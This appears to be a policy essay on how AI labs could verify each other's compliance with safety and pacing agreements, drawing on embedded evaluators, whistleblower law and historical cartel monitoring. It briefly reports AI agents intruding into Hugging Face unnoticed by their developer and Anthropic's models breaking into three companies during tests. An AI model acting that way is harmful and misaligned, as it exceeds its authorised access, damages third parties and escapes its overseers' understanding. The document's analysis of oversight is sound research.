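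Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work overall would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

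These figures would make a speed limit on recursive self-improvement hard to enforce. Suppose the labs agreed not to improve their models at more than 1.5 times the old rate. Anthropic would be in breach on the main estimate of 1.9 but in compliance on the estimate of 1.4, though both come from the same investigation. A waiting period is a cruder way to slow research, but compliance with it is much easier to judge.

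Readers can't settle the matter themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

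McCandlish's argument is convenient for Anthropic, but Armstrong and colleagues' model gives it some support. The October terms allow redactions only in narrow categories, so METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be a better test of how much Anthropic needs to hide.

### The accord, and whether evaluators resemble bank supervisors

When Anthropic published METR's terms, it had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could choose a friendly reviewer, show it very little, and still claim to have kept its word. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but a signatory that objected to another's review would have no agreed standard to cite and no penalty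 to invoke.

Amodei and Anthropic prefer to compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators station inside large banks. The jobs are similar, since both kinds of outsider have desks in the building and see internal records as the work goes on. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

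Karpf is right that embedded evaluators lack power, and Amodei partly concedes this by proposing legislation to require them. A contract between labs could provide some of that power without a law. For instance, it could treat dismissing an evaluator as a breach. A lab could still dismiss its evaluators, but its rivals would then be free to stop complying.

American bank examiners also report to a regulator, and the law keeps most of their findings confidential. Rival banks don't read those findings and instead rely on the regulator to act, but AI labs have no such regulator.

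### How independent are the evaluators?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Companies do give METR access to models and free usage, which it needs for its research and evaluations. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from owning Anthropic shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A charity with generous donors can meet that standard more easily than a business such as Faculty, the Accenture subsidiary that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator.

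Evaluators' career prospects also tie them to the labs they inspect. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He also calls AI safety a very small world. A waiting period before evaluators could join a lab they had inspected would reduce the temptation, but it would also deter some good people from becoming evaluators.

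The most serious worry is that evaluators depend on companies for access, and the best evidence for it comes from METR. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

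Still, METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including the May review and the one about the early warning threshold. So dependence on access hasn't made METR a mouthpiece for the company. Its effect is more likely to be on what METR leaves out. Such omissions matter more for a safety agreement than for a general risk report, because early evidence of a breach may support an unflattering claim without yet making it solidly defensible.

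### What a rival needs that the public doesn't

Anthropic's redactions hurt the public most. People who want to know how dangerous AI research has become need to see the reasons for METR's conclusions, but most of the evidence is missing, so they have to take METR's word for a great deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi suggests that Congress should obtain METR's full report of about 100 pages, by subpoena if necessary.

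A rival lab in a safety agreement would need to know less. OpenAI, for example, would need to know whether Anthropic had waited its 14 days or run the tests it promised, but not why Anthropic's models had improved. OpenAI would also want to know how likely Anthropic's evaluators were to notice a breach, and whether OpenAI's own evaluators were any stricter.

An intermediary could tell rival labs whether each was keeping its commitments without revealing its secrets. The labs would first turn their commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone had used a new frontier model for capability research during the wait, and agree on what evidence would settle each one. Evaluators inside each lab would check the job logs, access records and staff accounts, and leave the evidence in the building. They would then report each commitment to the intermediary as kept, broken or undetermined.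 The intermediary would pass only these findings to the other labs. Whether it should also be able to trigger a pause is a separate decision.

An answer of "couldn't tell" would need to have consequences, because otherwise a cheating lab would withhold the logs. The intermediary might send another reviewer into the building after the first such answer and treat a second one as a breach.

The timing of a report can also reveal secrets. If an evaluator reports that Anthropic has just started its 14-day wait, every rival learns that Anthropic has finished a new frontier model. Quarterly reports on fixed dates would hide this better but would delay the discovery of a breach. In the less patient version of the repeated game, where the labs could tolerate a lag of only 2.6 months, quarterly reports would be slightly too slow. Monthly reports would be fast enough but would reveal more.

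Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, to prevent leaks. This would make the system harder to run, because five labs would need five separate teams, and each lab might suspect that its rivals had more lenient ones. The intermediary could test the teams by arranging for someone senior at each lab to plant fake breaches, then reporting how often each team found them. This resembles Kimpson's advice to test power monitors with known training runs.

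Separate teams do have an advantage, since no single organisation would hold everyone's secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An intermediary that stored only one-word answers would be a much less attractive target.

Even so, six evaluators can't read everything at a company with about 5,300 employees, and a lab that set out to cheat would keep the relevant work away from them. Reuters also reported that the measures under discussion include having lab employees watch the embedded teams. That might protect trade secrets, but it would make it harder for anyone to speak to an evaluator in confidence. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had asked for private interviews with staff.

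## Employees who move, leak or report

A lab that hid a breach of the agreement from its embedded evaluators would still need its own staff to carry out the breach. Engineers would start the training run, researchers would read the results, and someone in finance would probably notice the cost. Any of them might later join a rival, talk to a journalist or a friend, or report the breach to an authority. Rivals don't have to negotiate for this source of information, and a cheating lab can't shut it off by refusing inspectors.

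| Channel | Speed | Reliability | Legal risk for the employee | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a rival | Weeks or months | First-hand, but out of date from the day the employee leaves | Low for changing jobs, high for passing on secrets | One rival |
| Talking to the press or friends | Hours to months | Mixed: often partial and anonymous | High: the employer can usually dismiss or sue | Everyone, or a handful of people |
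| Reporting to an authority | Quick to report, slow to investigate | Potentially the best, because investigators can demand documents | Lowest, if the law covers the subject | The authority, and perhaps nobody else |

The employee is safest when talking to an official, who has no duty to tell the other labs anything.

### Taking a job at a rival

Changing employers is easy in California, where most of the frontier labs are based. State law has voided most non-compete clauses since 1872, and a statute in force since 2024 extends this to contracts signed in other states. An engineer can leave Anthropic on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday. Moving can take longer elsewhere, such as in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and courts will enforce a non-compete they consider reasonable. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict non-competes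 to keep elite researchers.

People often move between the labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire measured the share of recruits who were still with their employer after two years, which Dataconomy reports as 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. In August, Fortune (2026) published more recent data from the research firm Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

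A retention rate of 78% over two years means that about 1% of staff leave each month. If 200 people at DeepMind knew about a breach, roughly two of them would leave in a typical month, and at least one would join Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. This estimate is crude because it combines two datasets that cover different people and years, but it suggests that at least one person who knows a widely shared secret will soon work for a competitor.

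Trade secret law limits what an engineer who changes labs can tell the new employer. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Engineers can use their general skills in a new job, but not their old employer's training methods, and the date of an unannounced training run might also qualify as a secret. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the old employer can sue an engineer who discloses a secret, and it can also sue the new employer if that company knew, or should have known, that it was getting one. Labs therefore have good reason to tell recruits to bring nothing with them. As a result, OpenAI might learn informally from a former Anthropic engineer that Anthropic had broken an agreement, but be unable to say how it knew.

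The flow of staff is also lopsided. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. If labs relied on job moves to police each other, Anthropic would learn much more about its rivals than they would learn about Anthropic.

### From OpenAI's exit agreements to SB 53

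In 2024, contracts were the main obstacle to AI lab employees speaking out. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about broad confidentiality agreements and said ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal.

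California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of both complaints. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), developers may not use a policy or contract to stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. This protection does not cover disclosures to journalists or rival labs.

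Under SB 53, any employee can report a violation of the law, but only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a danger that breaks no law. That danger must involve a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that nobody yet knows how many employees are in the second group. It might include most security staff or only a few members of a safety team.

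Breaking a promise to another lab isn't illegal in itself, so an employee who reported it would normally be protected only if the breach also created a catastrophic risk. Labs could extend that protection by writing their commitments to each other into the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow. Breaking the agreement would then also break state law, and the Institute for Law & AI lists failure to comply with the framework among the violations that any employee can report. A lab could still revise its framework before breaking the commitment, but it would have to publish a justification for any material change, which its rivals could read.

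The protection is weak in places. The California labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a trivial sum for a frontier lab, though the employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation. The law doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Outside evaluators aren't covered either, so METR staff who work inside Anthropic have less legal protection than Anthropic employees.

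SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to the board. This is useful when leaders don't know about a problem, but much less so when they ordered the breach.

Federal law has no equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover employees, contractors and former staff, and would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without the 50-person threshold. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).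 If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers by then.

Congress could also replace California's rules. According to the office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a House proposal, the proposal would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It has its own whistleblower provisions, but Sayidali and colleagues regard Grassley's bill as stronger.

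The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people and more kinds of disclosure. It covers contractors and relatives of the whistleblower, and it protects people who go to the press if an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Grassley's bill to protect public disclosure in a similar way. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself. However, the directive does not cover breaches of a private agreement between labs, and its protection works through member states' laws, so it would do little for an engineer in San Francisco.

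After Anthropic's stock market listing in November, an employee who knew that the prospectus misdescribed the pretraining delay could also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission as securities fraud. The commission can pay for such information, whereas Grassley's bill offers no reward. Antitrust authorities go further and grant leniency to cartel members that confess.

### How many people have to know

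Suppose that each employee who knows about a breach has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it in any month, and that each decides independently. If k people know, the chance that at least one of them discloses it is:

1 − 0.999^k

| People who know | Chance of disclosure in a month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 50 months |
| 200 | 18% | 5.5 months |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 months |

In the repeated game, restraint required a 7% to 31% chance of detection each month. Reaching that range would take about 70 to 370 informed employees. A large pretraining run at a company with thousands of staff could plausibly involve that many.

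Nobody has measured the monthly chance that an informed employee reveals a breach, assumed here to be 0.1%. That figure isn't obviously too high, because by the estimate above about 0.6% of DeepMind's staff join one of three rivals each month, and only one in six of them would need to mention the breach. If the chance were 0.01%, though, even 1,000 informed employees would give only about a 10% chance each month that the breach is revealed.

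The bigger weakness is the assumption that employees decide independently. They work in the same building, hold the same shares and hear the same arguments from the same managers. Suppose the staff at nine labs out of ten are loyal and would never disclose a breach, while each informed person at the tenth has a 1% chance of doing so every month. The average monthly chance per person is still 0.1%. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 informed people at a given lab discloses a breach within a month falls from 63% to 10%, and adding more people or more time would not raise it above 10%.

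Rivals can also infer less from silence when employees' decisions are correlated. If 200 people knew about a breach and each decided independently whether to disclose it, the chance of hearing nothing for a year would be only 9%, so a quiet year would be decent evidence that the lab was complying. In the correlated example, that chance is 90%, so rivals could infer almost nothing from a quiet year.

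There are good reasons to expect some correlation between employees' decisions about whether to report. Staff may all believe that their lab has to stay ahead because its competitors are worse. The people most likely to object may also have left already. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a survey of possible routes to very capable AI, describes the people leaving OpenAI as disproportionately safety researchers, who go to Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded staff stay or return. That would leave OpenAI with fewer potential whistleblowers and Anthropic with more. Correlation can also increase reporting, since one person who speaks may make it easier for colleagues to follow.

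A lab can also split up the work so that fewer people know it is breaking the agreement. If 200 people contributed but only 20 knew about the breach, the monthly chance of disclosure would fall from 18% to 2%, even if each person decided independently whether to disclose it. This secrecy slows research because people can't ask their colleagues for help, and those who don't know may still wonder where the chips have gone. A short breach, such as using a new model for capability research during a 14-day wait, might need only a few people anyway.

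Automation reduces the number of people who could disclose a breach, even without deliberate secrecy. On Anthropic's own index, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. If AI systems did 90% of the work that 200 people do now, 20 people would be left to disclose a breach. This problem most affects limits on recursive self-improvement, because breaching them means handing research over to AI.

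### What insiders have revealed, and what they haven't

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers seriously think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He had been there four months, after working at OpenAI, and left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. Fortune (2026) quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. It also reports that he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

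In 2024, Kokotajlo had to risk a fortune to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. In a large change from then, Hubinger described his own employer's work as a possible cause of human extinction while he still worked there. More than 1,200 staff had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter six weeks earlier.

But Coxon was describing a belief and did not allege a breach. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what pressure to race might do later. A rival checking Anthropic's compliance would have found this mildly reassuring. It would have learned more from his remark that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead, because staff who think that way may also excuse a breach.

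Insiders revealed less about the conduct that mattered most in 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public first heard of the Hugging Face intrusion from the victim. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the agents' activity weeks earlier, but OpenAI hadn't understood what its agents were doing, and employees can't report a breach that they don't recognise. Anthropic's models also broke into three companies during tests, which the public learned from Anthropic's own announcement on 30 July.

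Employees also still fear retaliation. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone who still works there.

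### Unreliable accusations and copied secrets

Leaks are selective because an employee sees only part of the company, chooses which part to describe, and may have a grievance or a financial interest. Coxon still owned OpenAI shares when he criticised Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this influenced him, but a lab facing a specific accusation from someone in his position would bring it up. Coxon's resignation cost him money, but the newsletter writer Alberto still mentioned the possibility that it was part of an orchestrated campaign, though he thought it didn't matter whether it was. Labs can deny anonymous leaks even more easily. Readers could not tell whether Reuters' two unnamed sources or Anthropic had described the October talks about evaluators correctly.

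By a rough calculation, rivals could learn little from an accusation made without evidence. Suppose each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees has a 0.01% chance each month of making a false or mistaken accusation. Rivals would then hear at least one in 41% of months even if Anthropic had kept every promise. If Anthropic had broken a promise and 200 people knew, each with the 0.1% chance used above, rivals would hear an accusation, true or false, in 52% of months. Labs that went back to racing after any accusation would soon end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

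A detailed accusation is much more useful. If someone says that a particular cluster started pretraining on a particular night, an evaluator can check the job log the next morning. Labs could also lower the legal risk by promising not to enforce confidentiality agreements or trade-secret claims against staff who take evidence of a breach to the intermediary. Employees would then have a safe way to report to someone whose job is to inform the other labs, which neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill provides.

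The other objection is that people who change jobs carry research ideas as well as news of cheating. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of American job records from 2010 to 2023, uses the moves of about 1.2 million AI workers to map how know-how could pass between firms. Hiring from rivals has opposite effects on a safety agreement. If rivals can hire the people who made a secret advance, the cheat's lead won't last, and the threat to resume racing remains a real punishment. But hiring also keeps the labs close together in the race, which is where Roussel and colleagues found racing hardest to avoid. It also gives every lab a legitimate reason to divide research among teams that don't talk to each other, which protects its methods but also makes any breach of the agreement harder to notice.

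Amodei describes how recruitment might help without anyone revealing a secret. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

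He names no practice or company, and he has an obvious interest in being believed. His account is still plausible, because labs compete hard for a small number of people. If it is right, a lab caught cheating would lose recruits as well as its rivals' restraint, and losing recruits would hurt even if the lab's lead had grown too large for rivals to close by racing. But candidates can reward only what they can see from outside, such as a lab publishing its risk reports or letting in evaluators. When they accept a job, they don't know whether the lab waited 14 days before putting its newest model to work.

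## How illegal cartels check compliance without courts

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to keep prices up, usually by limiting how much each of them sells. Its members have reason to distrust one another because any of them could earn more by undercutting the agreed price. Where cartels are illegal, members can't sue one that cheats, and they must hide the agreement from customers and the authorities. Some cartels have still lasted for many years. Harrington (2006), in *How Do Cartels Operate?*, used about 20 European Commission cases to work out how cartels sustain their agreements. Cartels exist to overcharge people, so they are no guide to whether AI labs should cooperate, but they do show how well rivals can police each other without courts.

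### Telling a cheat from bad luck

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), a paper on markets with few sellers, Stigler argued that secret price cuts were the main threat to a cartel. A member publicly charges the agreed price but privately offers some buyers a discount. The other members see only that they have lost a few customers, which also happens by chance, so Stigler considered policing a cartel "a problem in the theory of information".

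*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a dice game to show how more observations help distinguish cheating from bad luck. With a fair die, you expect to lose 15 rounds out of 50, but you would lose at least 20 about 8% of the time. You would lose at least 40 rounds out of 100 only 2% of the time, and at least 400 out of 1,000 almost never. Cartel members can also become more certain by waiting for more evidence, but the cheat makes money in the meantime.

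Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel that enforces its agreement without proof of cheating. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean that someone cheated or that customers bought less. Whenever the price falls too far, all the firms compete hard for a while and then go back to the agreement. The threat of these price wars makes cheating unprofitable, so nobody in the model cheats, and every price war punishes innocent firms. The firms still have to fight them, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

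The repeated game described earlier can show how much two AI labs would lose from such false alarms. In that game, each lab gets 10 from a month of mutual restraint, 15 from a month of cheating and 6 from a month of racing, and the discount factor is 0.95. Suppose that a month of cheating sets off an alarm half the time, that honest conduct sometimes sets one off too, and that both labs race for a fixed period after any alarm.

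| Chance of a false alarm in an honest month | Months of racing needed to deter cheating | Share of time spent racing though nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | None |
| 5% | 4 | 17% |
| 10% | 6 | 38% |
| 20% | No length is enough | Not applicable |

Unsupported accusations by employees would be far too unreliable to use as alarms, because rivals in the earlier example often heard them even when Anthropic had kept its promises. False alarms would also do more harm among AI labs than in a cartel, where a price war only costs the members money and gives their customers a few months of lower prices.

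### From quotas to repayment

Real cartels work hard to get better information. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes two that ran until mid-1995. One sold lysine, an animal feed additive, and the other citric acid, which is used in food and drinks. Each had five members, including the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM). A group of vitamin cartels involving the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche worked in much the same way.

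Cartel members first had to agree on what to count. The lysine producers at first agreed only on a price. It rose to $0.98 a pound after November 1992 but was back down to $0.68 by March 1993. Harrington reports that the cartel became highly effective once its members also agreed, in late 1993, on how much each could sell. The citric acid producers gave each member a share of the market based on its average sales over the previous three years, from 32% for Haarmann & Reimer to 5% for Cerestar.

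Dividing the market also caused fights. ADM built a large lysine plant, cut prices until it had about a third of world sales, and only then proposed a cartel. Harrington thinks it was building up the share it wanted as a quota. ADM also invited its rivals to inspect the plant to see how much it could produce, and a representative of the Japanese producer Ajinomoto tried to get a sample of the microbe ADM used. Similarly, an AI lab that expected a pause to freeze everyone's position would have a reason to speed up beforehand, and any rivals it let in to verify its capacity might learn its methods.

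Cartel members also had to stop each other from cheating in ways the agreement didn't cover. Producers of graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces, set prices by size. One of them, Showa Denko, introduced a 28.75-inch electrode at the price of a 28-inch one. Showa Denko withdrew the product after the others complained that this was cheating. Labs under a perplexity cap could similarly shift their effort to reinforcement learning.

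Once the quotas were in place, members reported their sales. By the seventh of each month, each citric acid producer sent its tonnage for every region to an office at Hoffmann-La Roche, which telephoned everyone's figures back to the members. In the lysine cartel, Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto turned the monthly reports into "scorecards" to discuss at quarterly meetings. Managers in the vitamin A and E cartel spoke every week. If the reports were honest, members would learn of excess sales in about a month, well under the 2.6-month delay that even the less patient labs in the repeated game could tolerate.

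Cartel members checked each other's sales reports. Swiss accountants audited the citric acid figures. In a cartel for sorbates, which are food preservatives, members compared the Japanese companies' reports with Japan's export statistics and found unreported sales, which they called "grey material". Sales staff and dealers passed on news of rivals' discounts. The lysine cartel kept working even though its checks missed some cheating. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors, nearly 5% of the yearly quota that Harrington and Skrzypacz list for it, and the Korean producer Cheil said that it had consistently understated its sales.

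Finally, members evened out their sales. A company ahead of its quota was supposed to slow down so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy product from those that had sold too little. In November 1991 the citric acid cartel calculated that Haarmann & Reimer would have to buy 7,000 tons from ADM. Haarmann & Reimer resisted, but made the purchase after a Hoffmann-La Roche executive, who chaired the cartel, warned that a refusal would undermine the trust they all depended on.

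A company that only has to give back its excess sales doesn't lose much by trying to cheat. Harrington suggests that these purchases mainly compensated the other members, while the threat of a price war made companies go through with them. When Sewon, another Korean lysine producer, demanded a quota increase from 37,000 to 50,000 tons, ADM threatened to push the American price down to $1.30 a kilo, against Sewon's target of $2.20, and sell five times as much in Korea. An older, legal cartel wrote its penalty into the contract. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country paid $4 for every ton above its quota and received $2 for every ton below it.

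### Why members mostly told the truth

A cartel member that sells more than agreed could leave the extra sales out of its report. Harrington and Skrzypacz use a model to explain why members might report honestly. In the model, each member pays the others a fixed amount for every ton it reports selling. Suppose there are five members and the payment is $100 a ton, split equally among the other four. A member that takes a ton of business from a rival pays $100 and loses the $25 it would have received if the rival had made the sale. Taking the business therefore costs $125 a ton, and a high enough payment makes undercutting the agreed price unprofitable.

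The payment also gives members a reason to report too little. In the model, they deal with this by looking at the total of all their reports, so they never need to find out who lied. They know roughly how much customers buy, and the lower the total, the more likely they are to abandon the cartel. A member that hides a ton saves $100 but puts all its future cartel profits at slightly greater risk.

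This works only if demand is fairly steady. If it varied a lot, honest reports would often add up to a low total, and the cartel would keep collapsing for no reason. In a simple version of the model, with average demand μ, maximum demand M and n members, very patient members can sustain the cartel if:

μ / (M − μ) > n − 1

If every level of demand between the minimum and the maximum is equally likely, three members can sustain a cartel when the maximum is less than three times the minimum. With four members, the maximum has to be less than twice the minimum, and with five, less than 1.67 times. Harrington and Skrzypacz think many real cartels could meet this condition, because most sell commodities whose demand rarely changes unexpectedly.

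If customers buy about the same amount of lysine every month, a company that secretly sells more leaves less for the others. AI labs have no comparable total. A lab that secretly trains a model takes nothing from its rivals that month, and the labs' declared training doesn't have to add up to any particular figure. Chip suppliers' delivery records come closest, but they give only an upper limit on how much training the labs could have done.

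Harrington and Skrzypacz also note that a company can prove it made a sale by producing the invoice, but can't prove that it made no other sales. Labs have the same difficulty proving that they did no undeclared training.

### Hired monitors and mild punishments

Four plasterboard producers in a cartel sent their sales figures to an independent consultant every quarter. He told them only the total, so each could calculate its own market share but not the others'. Makers of isostatic graphite did the same without a consultant by passing a calculator around the table and each adding its own sales. Members can't tell from a total who cheated, and one plasterboard producer came to believe that its rivals were giving the consultant false figures. Harrington says it is unclear how well members could enforce an agreement this way. The intermediary suggested earlier for AI labs would also protect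 members' secrets, but it would report on each lab separately.

A cartel in organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics, lasted from 1971 to 1999, according to the European Commission's 2003 decision. The Swiss consultancy AC-Treuhand took over running it from another Swiss firm in the 1990s. AC-Treuhand kept the original agreements in its safe, calculated how far each member had deviated from its quota, and reimbursed travel costs so that meetings would leave no trace in the members' accounts. Members that sold less than their quota could ask for compensation that reflected their lost profit.

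The Commission fined AC-Treuhand a symbolic €1,000. In 2009 it fined the firm €348,000 for similar work with makers of heat stabilisers, and the EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2015. Competitors can therefore find a bookkeeper they all accept, but the bookkeeper shares the legal risk if the agreement is unlawful. An evaluator asked to police a pact between AI labs would first want to settle whether the pact is lawful.

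American sugar refiners took a different approach in 1928, when they began working together through a trade association, the Sugar Institute. They agreed to announce their prices publicly and stop giving customers special terms, which made secret discounts easier to spot, but they didn't set prices or quotas. Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, studied how the Institute developed its system for sharing information. Their later paper, *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), draws on detailed notes of the refiners' weekly meetings, where refiners could explain an unusual deal before the others mistook it for cheating. When refiners were caught cheating, the retaliation was usually limited, and the agreement survived until the Supreme Court ruled against many of the Institute's practices in 1936.

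When the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's fixed their commissions in the 1990s, they exchanged lists of clients who had already signed up on the old terms, so that neither would mistake those deals for cheating. AI labs could likewise exchange lists of training runs that were already under way when an agreement began.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) gives statistical support for mild responses. International cartels with a plan for compensating members were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Levenstein and Suslow conclude, "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Part of the reason may be that cartels already in trouble have more cheating to punish. Even so, labs shouldn't rely on a grim trigger, which permanently ends cooperation after any breach, if they could settle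 small breaches as they arise.

### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared studies of many groups of cartels and found that the average lifetime ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Individual lifetimes varied widely. Among 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six, and a few lasted much longer. An aluminium phosphide cartel collapsed within a year because a major producer wouldn't cooperate, while the sorbates cartel ran from 1979 to 1997.

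Most of the recent evidence comes from cartels that got caught. Harrington warns that these may be the less effective ones, in which case the figures underestimate how well cartels can work. Prosecutors may also have picked the easiest cases. Levenstein and Suslow include several studies of older international cartels, which were often legal outside the United States. Their members could meet openly and sign contracts, but no court would enforce those contracts. AI labs with only an antitrust waiver would be in roughly the same position. Average cartel duration in those studies ranged from 3.7 to 7.3 years, which is longer than many pacing proposals would need.

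Cartels most often ended because of new competitors or disputes over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed. Cheating and poor monitoring ended them only occasionally. High prices attract new competitors. The AI equivalent would be a developer that never signs the safety agreement. Disputes often started when a member expanded. Chinook, a producer of the feed additive choline chloride, left its cartel in 1994 after building a new plant and demanding a larger share. A lab that had just opened a huge data centre might do the same.

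The cartels that economists can study are mostly ones whose members found a workable way to check compliance, so these cases don't show that monitoring is easy. Companies that couldn't watch one another may never have formed a cartel, or may have given up before anyone recorded it.

### How leniency turns distrust against a cartel

Antitrust authorities use the members' distrust to break cartels up. Under an American programme that the Justice Department expanded in 1993, the first company to confess can escape prosecution, while the others face fines. Each member therefore has to worry that another will confess first. Suppose a company gains $50 million if the cartel survives, loses $200 million if another member confesses first, and breaks even if it confesses now. It should stay silent only if it thinks the chance of another member confessing is below 20%. The company's choice resembles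 the assurance game, except that the authorities are trying to destroy trust.

Levenstein and Suslow credit the expanded leniency programme with most of the rise in American prosecutions of international cartels. Their 2011 study found that cartels became significantly more likely to end, for any reason, after 1995. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* says that shorter lifetimes may indicate that leniency is working. In the vitamins case, the French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed and paid no American fine, while Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million.

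Cartels also have to worry about informers. According to the US Department of Justice (2000), an informer helped the FBI secretly tape the lysine cartel's meetings, and the tapes were first shown publicly at the trial of three former top ADM executives. But the risk of getting caught doesn't deter every company. The department says Hoffmann-La Roche stayed in the vitamins conspiracy even while it was pleading guilty over citric acid.

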